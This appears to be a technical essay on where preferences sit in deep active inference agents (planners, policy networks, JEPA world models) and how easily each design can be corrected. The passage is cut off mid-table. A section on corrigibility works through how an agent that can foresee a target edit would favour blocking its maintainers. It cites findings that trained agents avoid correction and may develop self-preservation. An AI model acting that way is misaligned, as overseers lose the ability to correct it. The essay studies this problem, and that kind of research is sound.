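# Where preferences live in deep amortized active inference agents

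## Preferences, planning and amortization in active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed to explain how brains work. Engineers now also use it to build artificial agents. An active inference agent uses a probabilistic model of its surroundings to infer what is going on, and then to choose actions that should bring about the outcomes it prefers. The designer specifies these preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probability for more preferred outcomes. Reinforcement learning, the more common way to train agents, uses a numerical reward for a similar purpose.

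Deep active inference agents use neural networks in place of the original theory's small tables of numbers, which lets them work from camera images or control continuous movements. Some of these agents use the preference distribution each time they plan. Others use it only during training, after which it affects their behavior only through the network's learned weights. This difference matters mainly when someone wants to correct the agent, because changing the distribution has no effect on an agent that no longer uses it.

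### The generative model and free energy

The agent's generative model describes how hidden states of the world change under its actions and how those states produce observations. A hidden state s might be a robot's position, and an observation o the image from its camera. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019), an introduction for readers who know reinforcement learning, gives the simplest version as P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s). P(s) is the agent's belief about the state before it makes the observation, and P(o | s) is the probability that state s produces observation o.

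Perception runs the model backwards, from observation to state. Doing this exactly means summing over every state that could have produced the observation, which is usually far too many. So the agent keeps an approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it until a quantity called variational free energy is as low as possible:

F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s)) − E[ln P(o | s)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another; it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. E is an average over states, weighted by Q(s). The KL term penalizes beliefs that differ from the prior, and the other term measures how well the believed states explain the observation. F is never less than −ln P(o), the "surprise" of the observation under the model, so an agent that lowers F is finding a good explanation for its observation.

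No goal appears anywhere in this formula. Minimizing F gives the agent a belief about its situation and leaves open what to do next.

### The target distribution

A separate distribution over outcomes, the target distribution T(o), encodes the agent's goals. Many papers call it the agent's prior preferences. As Champion, Bowman and colleagues point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, some of the literature writes it as P(o), which is also the symbol for the model's prediction of its observations. The two distributions can disagree completely. For example, a robot's model may predict a flat battery by noon while its target gives that outcome almost no probability. Keeping them separate lets people, at least in principle, change what the agent seeks without changing what it believes.

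A designer who already has a reward function can convert it into a target distribution over outcomes. Sajid and colleagues do this with the softmax, which exponentiates each outcome's utility and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. An agent that matches this target may still behave differently from a reward maximizer, because it tries to reach outcomes in proportion to their target probabilities instead of spending all its time in the best state.

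The shape of the target matters as well as its peak. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested this in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* with a grid of nine tiles, on which agents had to learn their way from one corner to the opposite one. A "hard" target put nearly all its probability on a single tile, and a "soft" one spread it out according to distance. Some agents received a different target for each time step, and these targets traced out a route. All ten agents with hard targets and a route reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward. Agents with one fixed target for the whole episode were less reliable, but they eventually discovered all six shortest routes and learned more about how the grid worked than the guided agents did. This matters for correcting an agent by giving it a new target, because a planner can follow that target only through parts of the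 world that its model covers, and an agent trained on one route may have learned too little about the others.

Torresan and colleagues add that someone generally has to specify the target in advance, because most active inference agents cannot learn what they should do.

### Expected free energy

To plan, the agent needs a score for futures that have not happened yet. That score is the expected free energy, or EFE. For a plan π, meaning a sequence of actions, one common way to write it at a single future time step is:

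G(π) = −E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))] − E[ln T(o)]

Q(s | π) is the agent's forecast of the state if it follows the plan, and Q(s | o, π) is what it would believe about the state after also observing o. The averages run over the outcomes the model forecasts for the plan. A lower score is better, and for a longer plan the agent adds up the scores of the separate steps.

The KL divergence term is the information term, which measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to shift. Because of the minus sign, a plan that teaches the agent more gets a lower score. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, a survey of deep active inference, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that would look for the light switch before handling objects in a dark room. Some versions of the score also credit the agent for learning about its own model's parameters.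 The last term, −E[ln T(o)], is the preference term and the only one that contains the target.

Rearranging the same score gives a form that is sometimes easier to use:

G(π) = KL(Q(o | π) ‖ T(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

The KL term, called risk, now measures how far the outcomes the agent forecasts are from those in the target. The other term, called ambiguity, penalizes states whose observations are hard to predict, because H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

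Some papers put the target over hidden states instead of observations. Theorists assume that target states produce observations exactly as the generative model describes, so that they can derive all the common versions of EFE from one definition. Champion and colleagues show that this assumption limits which preferences a designer can express. For example, if a sensor reports the right one of two states 80% of the time, even a target that puts all its weight on state A yields a reading of "A" only 80% of the time, so no target over states corresponds to a preference of 0.9 for that reading.

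Theorists also disagree about how to justify EFE. Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification for the version with a target over observations. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) derives the minimization of EFE from ordinary variational inference, but only after adding special priors that favour keeping options open and visiting informative states. This dispute matters little for where preferences sit, since every version of EFE includes a target.

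### From scores to actions

The agent turns scores into probabilities with a softmax over plans:

P(π) = exp(−ζ G(π)) / Σ exp(−ζ G(π′))

The sum runs over all the plans π′ under consideration. The agent almost always takes the plan with the lowest EFE when the precision ζ is high, and chooses nearly at random when ζ is close to zero. Implementations vary. Torresan and colleagues, for instance, also take into account how well each plan fits the observations so far, and their agents then take the action with the highest total probability across the plans.

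A planner does this calculation at the moment of action. It simulates each plan's consequences, scores them against the target and chooses the best plan. The number of plans to score grows exponentially with their length. With four possible actions, there are 256 four-step plans and more than a million ten-step plans. Practical planners search only the promising ones, and even that can be slow.

### Amortization

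Amortization avoids the repeated work by training a network to output the answer directly. For inference, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that a single set of network parameters, learned once, can map any observation to a belief, replacing the separate optimization otherwise needed to find the best Q for each new observation. According to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, the name comes from spreading the heavy computation of training over many later uses, each of which needs little.

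Amortization also applies to action. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) classify reinforcement learning algorithms by whether they work out actions afresh for each state (iterative) or learn a function from states to actions (amortized). The iterative methods are mostly planners, while the amortized ones mostly choose actions without simulating the future.

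Deep active inference agents can amortize perception, action or both, and the choice matters greatly for preferences. Amortized perception uses an encoder, a network that takes an observation and outputs a belief about the hidden state. Its training objective is variational free energy, which contains no target, so the encoder need not contain a goal. A goal can still influence what the encoder learns, however. Mazzaglia and colleagues discuss models that learn to represent only what matters for a given task, and such a model may have discarded the details that a new goal requires.

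Amortized action uses a policy network, which maps the current state to action probabilities, or a value network, which estimates future EFE. The target enters the training signal of either network at every step, so what the network learns depends on the target. Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that such learned habits can be optimal in a stable environment but fall short in one with many rare and unexpected events. The training also did not prepare the network for a change of target.

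### Two actions and a swapped target

For example, suppose an agent has two actions, one that always leads to outcome A and one that always leads to outcome B, and would learn equally much from either. The target gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and the precision is 1.

The information terms are equal, so they cancel in the softmax and only −ln T(o) counts. That comes to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, for the action that leads to A, and −ln 0.1, or about 2.303, for the action that leads to B. Exponentiating the negatives of these scores gives back 0.9 and 0.1, which already sum to 1. The planner therefore chooses A nine times out of ten. (The match with the target is exact only because the precision is 1. At a precision of 2 the planner would choose A almost 99% of the time.)

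A policy network can also be trained on the same scores. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), a theoretical paper on learned world models, argues that a stochastic policy trained on EFE represents this softmax distribution itself. A perfectly trained network would therefore also output 0.9 and 0.1, and an observer could not tell it from the planner from behaviour alone.

Then the people in charge decide that B was the right goal all along, and they swap the two numbers in the target.

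| | Target favours A (0.9 and 0.1) | Target swapped to favour B (0.1 and 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A 0.1, B 0.9 |
| Policy network trained on the original target | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A 0.9, B 0.1 |

After the swap, the planner recomputes its scores and reverses its choice. The network keeps its old choice because its output depends only on the current state and its weights, which haven't changed. A value network would also fail, because it would still return 0.105 and 2.303. In either case, the part of the agent that predicts consequences doesn't need to change, because each action still has the same consequences.

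A correction, then, is a change that the people responsible for a trained agent make in what it should prefer. Three questions show how hard it is for a particular design:

- What must people change?
- What data and computing does the change take?
- How much of the old preference is left afterwards?

To change the preference of the planner in the example, people change two numbers. The agent then rescores its actions without new data, and nothing of the old preference remains. Changing the network's preference requires training its weights further against the new target, on either new experience or futures simulated by a world model. The old preference remains intact until that training begins, and only testing can show how much of it survives afterward. Many deep agents combine a network with a planner, so a new target can take effect in one part while the old one persists in the other.

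### Explicit preferences as a safety argument

Some researchers regard the separate target as a reason to build safe AI on active inference. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents the theory as a recipe for safe decision-making, in part because users can encode an agent's goals explicitly in its model. Wen (2025), a researcher at IBM, builds on this idea to propose correctable agents in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*. These agents would run on language models and keep their beliefs and preferences in separate plain-language statements that people could read and rewrite. Wen favors plain language on the grounds that, in a complex environment, a matrix of numerical preferences is no easier to read than a network's weights. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments.

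These arguments apply to agents that still use their target when they act. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, contrasts the explicit preferences and beliefs of active inference with deep policies trained end to end. But a policy network trained on EFE is also such a deep policy, even though its training signal comes from active inference.

Ease of correction is only one part of safety. Conjecture's essay argues that a planner with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortized agent tends to stay near the behaviour in its training data. On that view, the amortized agent may be more predictable even though it is harder to correct.

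In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) notes that people may want to correct an agent's goal because they specified it wrongly, the agent learned it wrongly, or they later revised it. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes made through designated channels. Almost any ordinary goal fails this test, because it is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it.

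In the two-action example, suppose the agent's target still favours A, but its model now covers the people who maintain it, so it can either let them swap the target or block them. If it lets them, it forecasts A one time in ten and B nine times. If it blocks them, it forecasts A nine times in ten, which exactly matches its current target. Ignoring the ambiguity term, the EFE is about 1.76 for letting them and 0 for blocking them, and at a precision of 1 the softmax gives blocking a probability of about 85%. The target is as easy to edit as before, but the agent's own planning now favours preventing the edit. An agent whose model covers only nine tiles has no such option, so most small experiments don't reveal the problem. In a grid world with a button that disables shutdown requests, Hudson found that standard training produced agents that avoid correction.

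Wen expects the drive to minimize surprise to make agents responsive to correction, but also expects self-preservation strategies to emerge. In an online discussion of AI safety, Leventov writes that it is "far from obvious" that active inference agents are corrigible even in principle. The arithmetic above supports Leventov's doubt, at least where the target is fixed and the agent can foresee the edit.

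In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent that is unsure of its objective treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would be bad, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that this requires the agent to have well-calibrated uncertainty and to take the human's interventions to be reasonably rational. Even then, an agent with another source for the same information may prefer to disable the switch and learn from that source first. The information term in EFE does not produce this deference by itself, because it rewards learning about the state of the world and treats the target as given. To get something like this deference, a designer would have to make people's wishes one of the hidden states that the agent tries to infer.

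## A planner with an explicit target: the Mountain Car agent of Çatal and colleagues

Swapping two probabilities corrected the planner in the two-action example. When an agent learns its own latent states, outcomes no longer have names like A and B, so people have to express the target as a region in a learned vector space. *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the simplest agents of this kind, small enough to follow from training to action.

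The agent's task is Mountain Car, a standard control problem. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to climb the hill from a standstill. It must first back up the left slope to gain momentum. The agent receives a noisy reading of the car's position but not of its velocity. At each time step it pushes left or right.

### From random driving to a plan

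The agent has three neural networks with 20 hidden neurons each. A transition network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A likelihood network predicts the position reading from the latent state. An encoder takes the previous latent state, the last action and the new reading, and outputs a belief about the current state. The latent state has four dimensions, and every network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian.

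Çatal and colleagues trained the three networks together, by minimizing variational free energy on data from an agent that pushed left and right at random. The trained agent could predict what a push would do, but it had no goal. To give it one, the researchers drove the car up the hill by hand, ran the encoder over the drive and took the latent state at the end, s_end. They then centred a Gaussian on that state:

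T(s) = N(s_end, 1)

The 1 is the Gaussian's standard deviation in each dimension. The agent's whole preference is therefore four numbers and this standard deviation, stored outside the networks.

When it plans, the agent can hold the throttle left or right for 30 steps, and then choose again twice. That gives eight sequences of 90 steps. Because the transition network forecasts only one step ahead, the agent estimates the more distant future by sampling. It simulates 100 trajectories for each option, then fits one Gaussian to the sampled latent states at each step and another to the position readings they would produce. The score of an option is:

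G_t(π) = Σ [KL(N(μ_s, σ_s) ‖ T(s)) + (1/ρ) H(N(μ_o, σ_o))] + Σ P(π′) G_{t+30}(π′)

The first sum covers the next 30 steps. The last sum adds the scores of the options π′ available to the agent after those steps, each weighted by the softmax probability of choosing it. The KL term is the risk, here measured over latent states, and H is the entropy of the forecast readings. The weight ρ sets the balance between risk and entropy. At ρ = 0.1, the agent multiplies the entropy term by ten.

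This entropy grows whenever the simulated trajectories diverge, even if the sensor is precise. A small ρ therefore makes the agent avoid plans whose results it cannot predict, which is closer to caution than to curiosity.

Çatal and colleagues tested the planner from a difficult starting point in the valley, when it had only a single position reading. In one version of the task, the car started with a random velocity, so pushing right from the start could reach the top if the car was already moving fast enough. With ρ above 1, the agent took the risk of pushing right immediately, while with ρ = 0.1 it backed up to the left first, which reached the top more predictably.

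In the other version, the car started at rest, so the model's forecasts were much more certain and the entropy terms were about ten times smaller. Even so, the KL term alone favoured driving straight at the hill. That term is summed over every step, and the increase from moving away from the hilltop for a while outweighed the decrease from eventually reaching it. The agent backed up first only with the extra weight on uncertainty, again with ρ = 0.1. Its success therefore depended on both the target and a weight that the researchers had tuned.

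### Changing the goal

Çatal and colleagues only used the hilltop as a target, but their formula also allows other targets, such as parking at the bottom of the valley. To make that change, someone would bring the car to rest at the bottom, run the encoder over the recording, and copy the final latent state into the centre of the Gaussian. At its next decision, the agent would compare its simulated futures with the new centre.

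The network weights don't change. The simulated trajectories don't depend on the target, so the agent could rescore the ones it already has by recalculating only the KL terms. The correction needs no new data apart from one short demonstration, and the old centre no longer affects the score.

This works because the target refers directly to latent states. In *Scaling active inference* (2019), Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues built a planner whose target refers to reward instead. The agent treats reward as one more observation and prefers more of it. It predicts a plan's reward with a network trained on past rewards. After every observation, it samples 1,000 plans of 12 steps, keeps the best 100, samples new plans around those, and repeats for ten rounds. This procedure, the cross-entropy method, is common in planners with continuous actions.

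Part of this agent's preference is in the learned weights of its reward network, even though it plans afresh at every step. If people change what they want to reward, editing the agent's target does not help, because "more reward" is still the right preference. They have to retrain the reward network on examples with the new rewards, but they can keep the transition network and the planner.

Tschantz and colleagues chose to plan afresh partly because a policy network fitted to past values of expected free energy does not suit a changing objective. On two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop, their planner performed well within 100 rounds of training and needed about a tenth as much data as a standard method without a world model.

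### When the encoder changes

Replacing the centre of the Gaussian is easy as long as the encoder stays the same. The four numbers have meaning only in the latent space that this encoder learned, and the training objective doesn't determine what each direction in that space represents. A second training run could produce an equally good model in which the hilltop has different coordinates.

*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* draws on a related proof by Klindt and colleagues that, for a newer family of encoders, training recovers the world's underlying variables only up to a rotation, even under ideal conditions. In a two-dimensional latent space, for example, the hilltop might be at (3, 0) and the valley floor at (0, 3). If retraining rotates the space a quarter turn clockwise, the hilltop moves to (0, −3) and the valley floor to (3, 0), where the hilltop used to be. Unless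 someone updates the stored target, the agent will now head for the valley floor.

The training loss could not be used to detect this, because a rotation preserves all distances and the model predicts as well as before. This is the reverse of the usual problem of correction, since the agent's preference changes even though people leave the target alone.

The remedy is to store the demonstration itself and run it through the new encoder after each retraining. The Mountain Car agent needs the whole recording, because a single position reading contains no information about velocity. Since the encoder uses the whole recording, the centre of the Gaussian may also reflect how fast the car was moving when the demonstrator reached the top. People who correct the target this way should check that the demonstration shows only what they want the agent to prefer.

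### The width of the target

The width w of the Gaussian target also matters, because a forecast's distance d from the centre adds d²/(2w²) to the KL term. Suppose a risky plan ends at the goal and a cautious one ends two units away, but the cautious plan's entropy is 0.3 lower. At ρ = 0.1, the entropy difference is worth 3 points.

| Width of the target | Cost of ending two units away | Plan with the better score |
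|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | Risky |
| 1 | 2 | Cautious |
| 10 | 0.02 | Cautious |

Çatal and colleagues write that an agent with a very narrow target ignores uncertainty, while one with a very wide target may settle in a neighbouring state and never reach the goal. They introduced ρ to restore the balance and found that a value of 0.1 worked well for the hilltop.

ρ can therefore still reflect the old goal. A new target with a different width changes how cautious the agent is, even if nobody intended that. A new target of the same width also changes the agent's caution if it lies further away in latent space, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. After a correction, people need to check the agent's caution as well as its destination.

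### Explicit targets that agents follow badly

A target that is easy to read and edit may still be a poor guide to behaviour. The nine-tile grid of Torresan and colleagues shows this clearly, because its agents had to learn only how their moves changed their position. Six of the 256 possible four-move plans reach the goal. The researchers trained ten agents with each kind of target for 200 episodes.

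Agents with hard targets that traced out a route reached the goal reliably. With soft targets of the same kind, some agents still missed it in several episodes after the main learning phase, which ended around episode 17. The success rate of agents with one fixed target dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and in most later episodes at least 60% of them reached the goal. Over the whole experiment, the goal tile made up 15% of the tiles visited by agents with a soft fixed target and 14.2% of those visited by agents with a hard one. The highest possible share was 20%, because the goal takes four moves to reach and each episode has five steps.

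The drop came from the KL term, which can favour plans the agent has hardly tried. Suppose a hard target gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A familiar plan reaches the goal after passing through three other tiles, each of which the agent predicts with certainty. Each of those three tiles adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the KL term, and the goal tile adds only about 0.1, for a total of 13.9.

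For an unfamiliar plan, the agent's forecast may be spread evenly over all nine tiles. The KL divergence from the target is then only about 1.9 per step, or 7.6 in total, so the planner gives the better score to a plan whose outcome it cannot predict. With a separate target for each tile along the route, the familiar plan's divergence would be only about 0.3, and it would get the better score.

Torresan and colleagues found that softer targets also reduce the problem. Their agents usually moved correctly anyway, because they added up the probabilities of all plans that recommended the same move. Trying the unfamiliar plans taught the agents where those plans led, which removed some of their false appeal.

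The Mountain Car agent has a similar difficulty, since it is also penalized for every step away from the goal. However, its weighted entropy term penalizes unpredictable plans, while the grid agents had no such term because they observed their position perfectly.

To correct an agent whose target is a route, people have to replace the whole route, so they need to know how to reach the new goal as well as what it is. In *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023) also regard choosing a suitable target as a major obstacle, and they consider a target for each time step harder to define than a final goal. Their planner works backwards from the last time step, so each action's score includes the score of the best actions that can follow it. It behaved sensibly in grid worlds when they specified only the final goal.

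### Old goals in the world model

The world model must also cover the new goal, and its coverage can depend on the agent's earlier preferences. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, studied this in an agent that looks for food and water on a six-by-six grid. The agent dies if its food, water or oxygen level falls too low, and drinking uses up oxygen because the water submerges it. It has to learn how its noisy body signals relate to its actual needs, which it does by counting how often each signal occurs with each level of need it infers.

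In one condition the preferences were fixed. In another, the program rewrote them at every step, so that water became more attractive as the agent believed itself thirstier, and food as it believed itself hungrier. The preferences affected only the planner's score, not the learning rule. Across 72 test layouts, agents with changing preferences survived for a larger share of each episode than agents with fixed ones, by 8 percentage points on average, so a planner can benefit from a target that changes constantly.

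The rewriting also changed what the agents learned. In a separate learning run, agents with changing preferences visited a smaller share of the possible need levels than agents with fixed preferences (by about 7 to 12 percentage points). Averaged over all levels, their learned model gave the correct signal a probability 0.02 to 0.04 lower, but it was slightly better on the levels they visited. Grimbly and colleagues explain that an agent committed to relieving one need experiences a narrower range of bodily states, so its model of the other states stays close to its initial guess.

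If an agent keeps learning while it pursues a goal, that goal can therefore affect what its world model learns. Correcting the target removes the old one from the score, but the model's forecasts are still best in the places where the old target led the agent. Fixing this requires new experience, although the planner was supposed to need only four new numbers.

Çatal and colleagues avoided this bias by collecting their data before the agent had any target. But random driving may seldom reach places that require a long, deliberate run-up. An alternative is to explore deliberately. In Mountain Car without rewards, Tschantz and colleagues compared an agent that sought information about its own model with one that sought only reward and one that added random noise to its actions. After 100 rounds, the information-seeking agent had covered more of the possible positions and velocities than either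 of the others, which should leave it better prepared for a goal chosen later.

### Planning towards a picture

Newer planners use the same basic design with far larger networks, and many rely on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a JEPA, an encoder turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and a predictor forecasts the next embedding from the current one and an action. The model doesn't need to reconstruct the image. People set a goal by supplying a picture of the desired result, and the planner searches for actions whose forecast embedding is close to the picture's.

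*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies this to a robot arm. The researchers trained an encoder on internet video and froze it, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video without rewards or task labels. The planner minimizes the distance between the forecast and the goal embedding, summed over all dimensions, then carries out one action and plans again.

Its pick-and-place test changes the target during the task. For the first four time steps, the target was a picture of the arm grasping the object; for the next ten, it was a picture of the object near its destination; and for the last four, it was a picture of the final position. The weights stayed the same throughout. In two labs absent from the training data, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box. Octo, a policy network that receives the goal picture as an input, succeeded in 15% and 10%.

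The intermediate pictures are another route that people have to provide. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that the task would otherwise require planning further ahead, where forecast errors accumulate. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well. They note that people may find it more natural to give goals in words.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a much smaller encoder and predictor together, with 15 million parameters in total and no rewards. Their planner scores a sequence of actions by its final forecast:

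C = ‖z_H − z_g‖²

Here z_H is the predicted embedding at the end of the plan and z_g is the embedding of the goal image. The objective scores only the last step, so it does not penalize moving away from the goal earlier in the plan. In Mountain Car, such an objective would not favor driving straight at the hill, provided the plan was long enough to include the car's return.

The model did well at pushing a block into place, with a success rate 18% higher than that of PLDM, an earlier planner also trained from pixels. It did worse than PLDM in the simplest test, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that their training method is poorly suited to such simple environments. They also report that the method is limited to short plans and needs data that cover the environment well.

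Goal pictures make a target easier to keep up to date, because people can run the same picture through the encoder again after retraining it. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), which trains larger predictors on data from many kinds of robots, the encoder stays frozen, so a stored goal embedding also remains valid when the predictor changes. But a target can include only the information the encoder keeps. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that training a model to predict embeddings does not by itself ensure that it retains the information needed to control a robot. They added training objectives meant to preserve that information, and reached the goal in 98% of block-pushing trials and 87% of trials in which a robot arm had to move a cube.

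None of these planners needs active inference to justify it, but *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* shows when they compute the same preference term. If the target is a Gaussian of width σ around the goal embedding, then:

−E[ln T] = ‖z − z_g‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The plan with the smallest squared distance is then the one that best satisfies the target. The paper also proves that the squared distance matches a KL divergence exactly if the embeddings spread out equally in all directions, as the regularizer in *LeWorldModel* encourages. Some other regularizers leave certain directions stretched, so the match is only approximate. *V-JEPA 2* sums absolute differences rather than squared ones, which corresponds to a target with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

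The match does not guarantee that states close in latent space are close in the world. The supporting proof covers encoders with as many dimensions as the world has independent variables, whereas *LeWorldModel* uses 192 dimensions for worlds with far fewer variables. A symmetric distance also cannot represent that some journeys are easier in one direction than the other. A car stalled halfway up the hill is close to the top but may need a long detour to get there, and a planner with a short horizon can wrongly count that position as progress.

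According to the same paper, no current JEPA planner computes how much a plan would reveal about the state of the world. When distance to the goal is the only term in the score, the width of the target multiplies every plan's score by the same factor, so it cannot change which plan scores best. This makes correction easier, because people can replace the goal without retuning a weight like ρ. However, the score also no longer rewards exploring the parts of the world that a new goal may require.

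Planning of this kind can still be slow. *V-JEPA 2* took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics processor, while *LeWorldModel* completes a plan in less than one second. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) train one model that can either plan or act directly as a policy. Çatal and colleagues had already suggested saving computation by training a policy network on their planner's choices, but such a network would keep driving to the hilltop after someone moved the target.

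## A value network and a policy network trained on rewards: Millidge's agent

*Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (Millidge, 2019) describes an agent that trains its policy network without a planner to copy. The agent learns from rewards how good each action is, trains the policy network on those estimates, and acts by sampling from that network. The target distribution appears only in the derivation of the algorithm, where a reward replaces it.

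### Four networks

The agent has a transition network, a policy network Q(a | s), a value network G_φ(s, a) and a perception network that translates observations into hidden states and back. The value network, with weights φ, estimates the total EFE that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s.

The first three networks learn by minimizing variational free energy, which here includes a term for action:

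KL(Q(a | s) ‖ P(a | s)), with P(a | s) = exp(−ζ G_φ(s, a)) / Σ exp(−ζ G_φ(s, a′))

P(a | s) is the softmax that a planner uses to choose among plans, applied to single actions. It is the target that the policy network learns to match, and the agent doesn't act on it directly. Millidge kept the precision ζ at 1 throughout.

### Replacing the preference with a reward

For a single time step, the EFE is −ln T(o) plus an information term. Millidge assumes that T(o) is proportional to exp(r(o)), where r(o) is the reward that comes with observation o. Then −ln T(o) equals −r(o) plus a constant, which Millidge drops. Active inference allows other kinds of preference, but using rewards let Millidge compare the agent with reinforcement learning.

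Dropping the constant matters when an episode can end early. If every course of action lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to each, so dropping it is harmless. In CartPole, one of Millidge's tasks, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls. Suppose the target covers two outcomes, upright (reward 1) and fallen (reward 0). The softmax gives "upright" a probability of about 0.73, so each upright step adds −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, to the EFE. If nothing else penalizes the end of the episode, the agent minimizes EFE by dropping the pole at once. If −r(o) replaces the log probability term, each upright step subtracts 1, and the agent should balance the pole for as long as it can.

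The training environment gives the agent a reward at each step. The agent has no list of outcomes with their probabilities and no network that predicts rewards.

### Learning the value of an action

To find the total EFE of an action exactly, the agent would have to simulate everything that might follow. Millidge uses bootstrapping instead, a standard method in reinforcement learning that builds each estimate partly from another estimate:

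Ĝ(s, a) = −r + I + γ E[G_φ(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, I is the information term, s′ is the next state, and the average is over the next actions a′ that the policy network might choose. The discount γ makes later steps count for less. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021), a doctoral thesis that describes the agent again, gives γ as 0.99. The value network learns by reducing the squared difference between G_φ(s, a) and Ĝ(s, a).

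Only r and I come from experience, and the rest is the network's estimate. But each update adds a little information from experience, and over many updates that information spreads from later states to earlier ones.

Two common techniques keep this process stable. A replay buffer stores the state, action, reward and next state from past steps, and the agent trains on random batches of them. A frozen copy of the value network estimates the value of the next state, and the agent updates this copy every fifty epochs.

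At each step, the agent infers the current state, samples an action from the policy network and carries it out. It then receives a new observation and a reward, computes Ĝ and the free energy, and adjusts its networks. It chooses actions without using a target, a simulated future or the value network, so after training it needs only perception and the policy network to act.

Millidge contrasts this with an earlier agent by Çatal and colleagues, which applied a softmax directly to a network's EFE estimates. That agent would be easier to correct, because changing the estimates immediately changes its actions. *Deep Active Inference for Partially Observable MDPs* (van der Himst and Lanillos, 2020) later combined Millidge's bootstrapped estimate with an encoder for tasks where the agent cannot observe the full state.

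### Results on three control tasks

Millidge tested the agent on CartPole and two other simulated tasks. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a jointed pendulum and loses a point for every step the arm spends below the horizontal. In Lunar Lander, it earns 100 points for landing on a pad and 10 for each leg on the ground, and loses 0.3 for every step it fires an engine. The agent observes the full state in all three tasks, so Millidge left out the perception network. The other networks had 100 hidden units each, and Millidge trained each agent 20 times, for 15,000 episodes each time.

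Millidge compared the agent with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action and has no policy network, and with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy network (the actor) on the estimates of a value network (the critic). On CartPole, of the three, only the active inference agent reached a mean score of 500, the maximum. It also did best on Acrobot. On Lunar Lander it performed about as well as the other two but worse than plain policy gradients, which use the total reward of whole episodes instead of a value network. Millidge attributes this to errors in the value network.

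These results are now of historical interest. The tasks have between four and eight state variables. Millidge presented the work as a demonstration and did little tuning of any agent.

In tests with parts of the algorithm removed, the agent did just as well without the information term. The transition network learned to predict CartPole so quickly that this term shrank to almost nothing long before the policy had settled. The entropy bonus, which favors keeping the policy's actions random, mattered much more. Without it, the agent did about as well as the actor-critic method. In some runs the policy collapsed, putting all its probability on one action, and the score fell to nearly zero. The bonus did not prevent these collapses, but it allowed the policy to recover.

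### What a correction has to reach

Millidge did not change the reward after training, but the algorithm shows what that would involve. The landing pad in Lunar Lander is always at the same coordinates. Suppose people want a trained agent to land further left.

They first have to edit the function that computes the reward, which belongs to the training environment, and then restart the training.

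The replay buffer still contains rewards from the old function. People can recompute them from the craft's position, which is in each record. (If the rewards had been human ratings, someone would have to rate the records again.) If they don't, the value network will learn from a mixture of old and new rewards. For example, if half the records of landing on the old pad give a reward of 100 and half give 0, training on squared error leads to an estimate of about 50.

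Once the rewards are corrected, the value network can learn new estimates, although its frozen copy keeps supplying old ones until the next refresh. The policy network changes last, because it never receives the reward and can change only as the value network's estimates change.

Millidge mentions a possible shortcut: taking the action probabilities P(a | s) from another agent's behaviour instead of from the EFE. People could then correct the policy by demonstration. But the value network would still contain the old preference, so resuming the usual training would move the policy back towards that preference.

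### A corridor whose reward moves

A corridor with four states, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, illustrates the delay. The agent can move left or right, and moving into a wall leaves it where it is. Reaching state 4 earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To keep the numbers simple, the discount is 0.9, there is no information term, and each update uses the best next action.

After training, the EFE of moving right is −10 from state 3 and −9 from state 2. Moving left has a higher EFE (−8.1 and −7.29 respectively) because the agent then has to come back. At a precision of 1, the policy network moves right 87% of the time in state 3 and 85% in state 2.

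Now people move the reward to state 1, where episodes now end, and make state 4 an ordinary dead end. They correct the stored rewards and the records of where episodes end. The buffer has no moves out of state 4, because episodes used to end there, so the agent has to collect some. Its old policy will soon take it there. To make the new values easy to see, suppose people also reset all value estimates to zero and leave the policy network unchanged for now. In each sweep, the agent updates its value estimate for every state and action once, using the estimates from the previous sweep.

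| Sweeps completed | EFE of moving left from state 2 | From state 3 | From state 4 | Policy's chance of moving right (states 2 and 3) |
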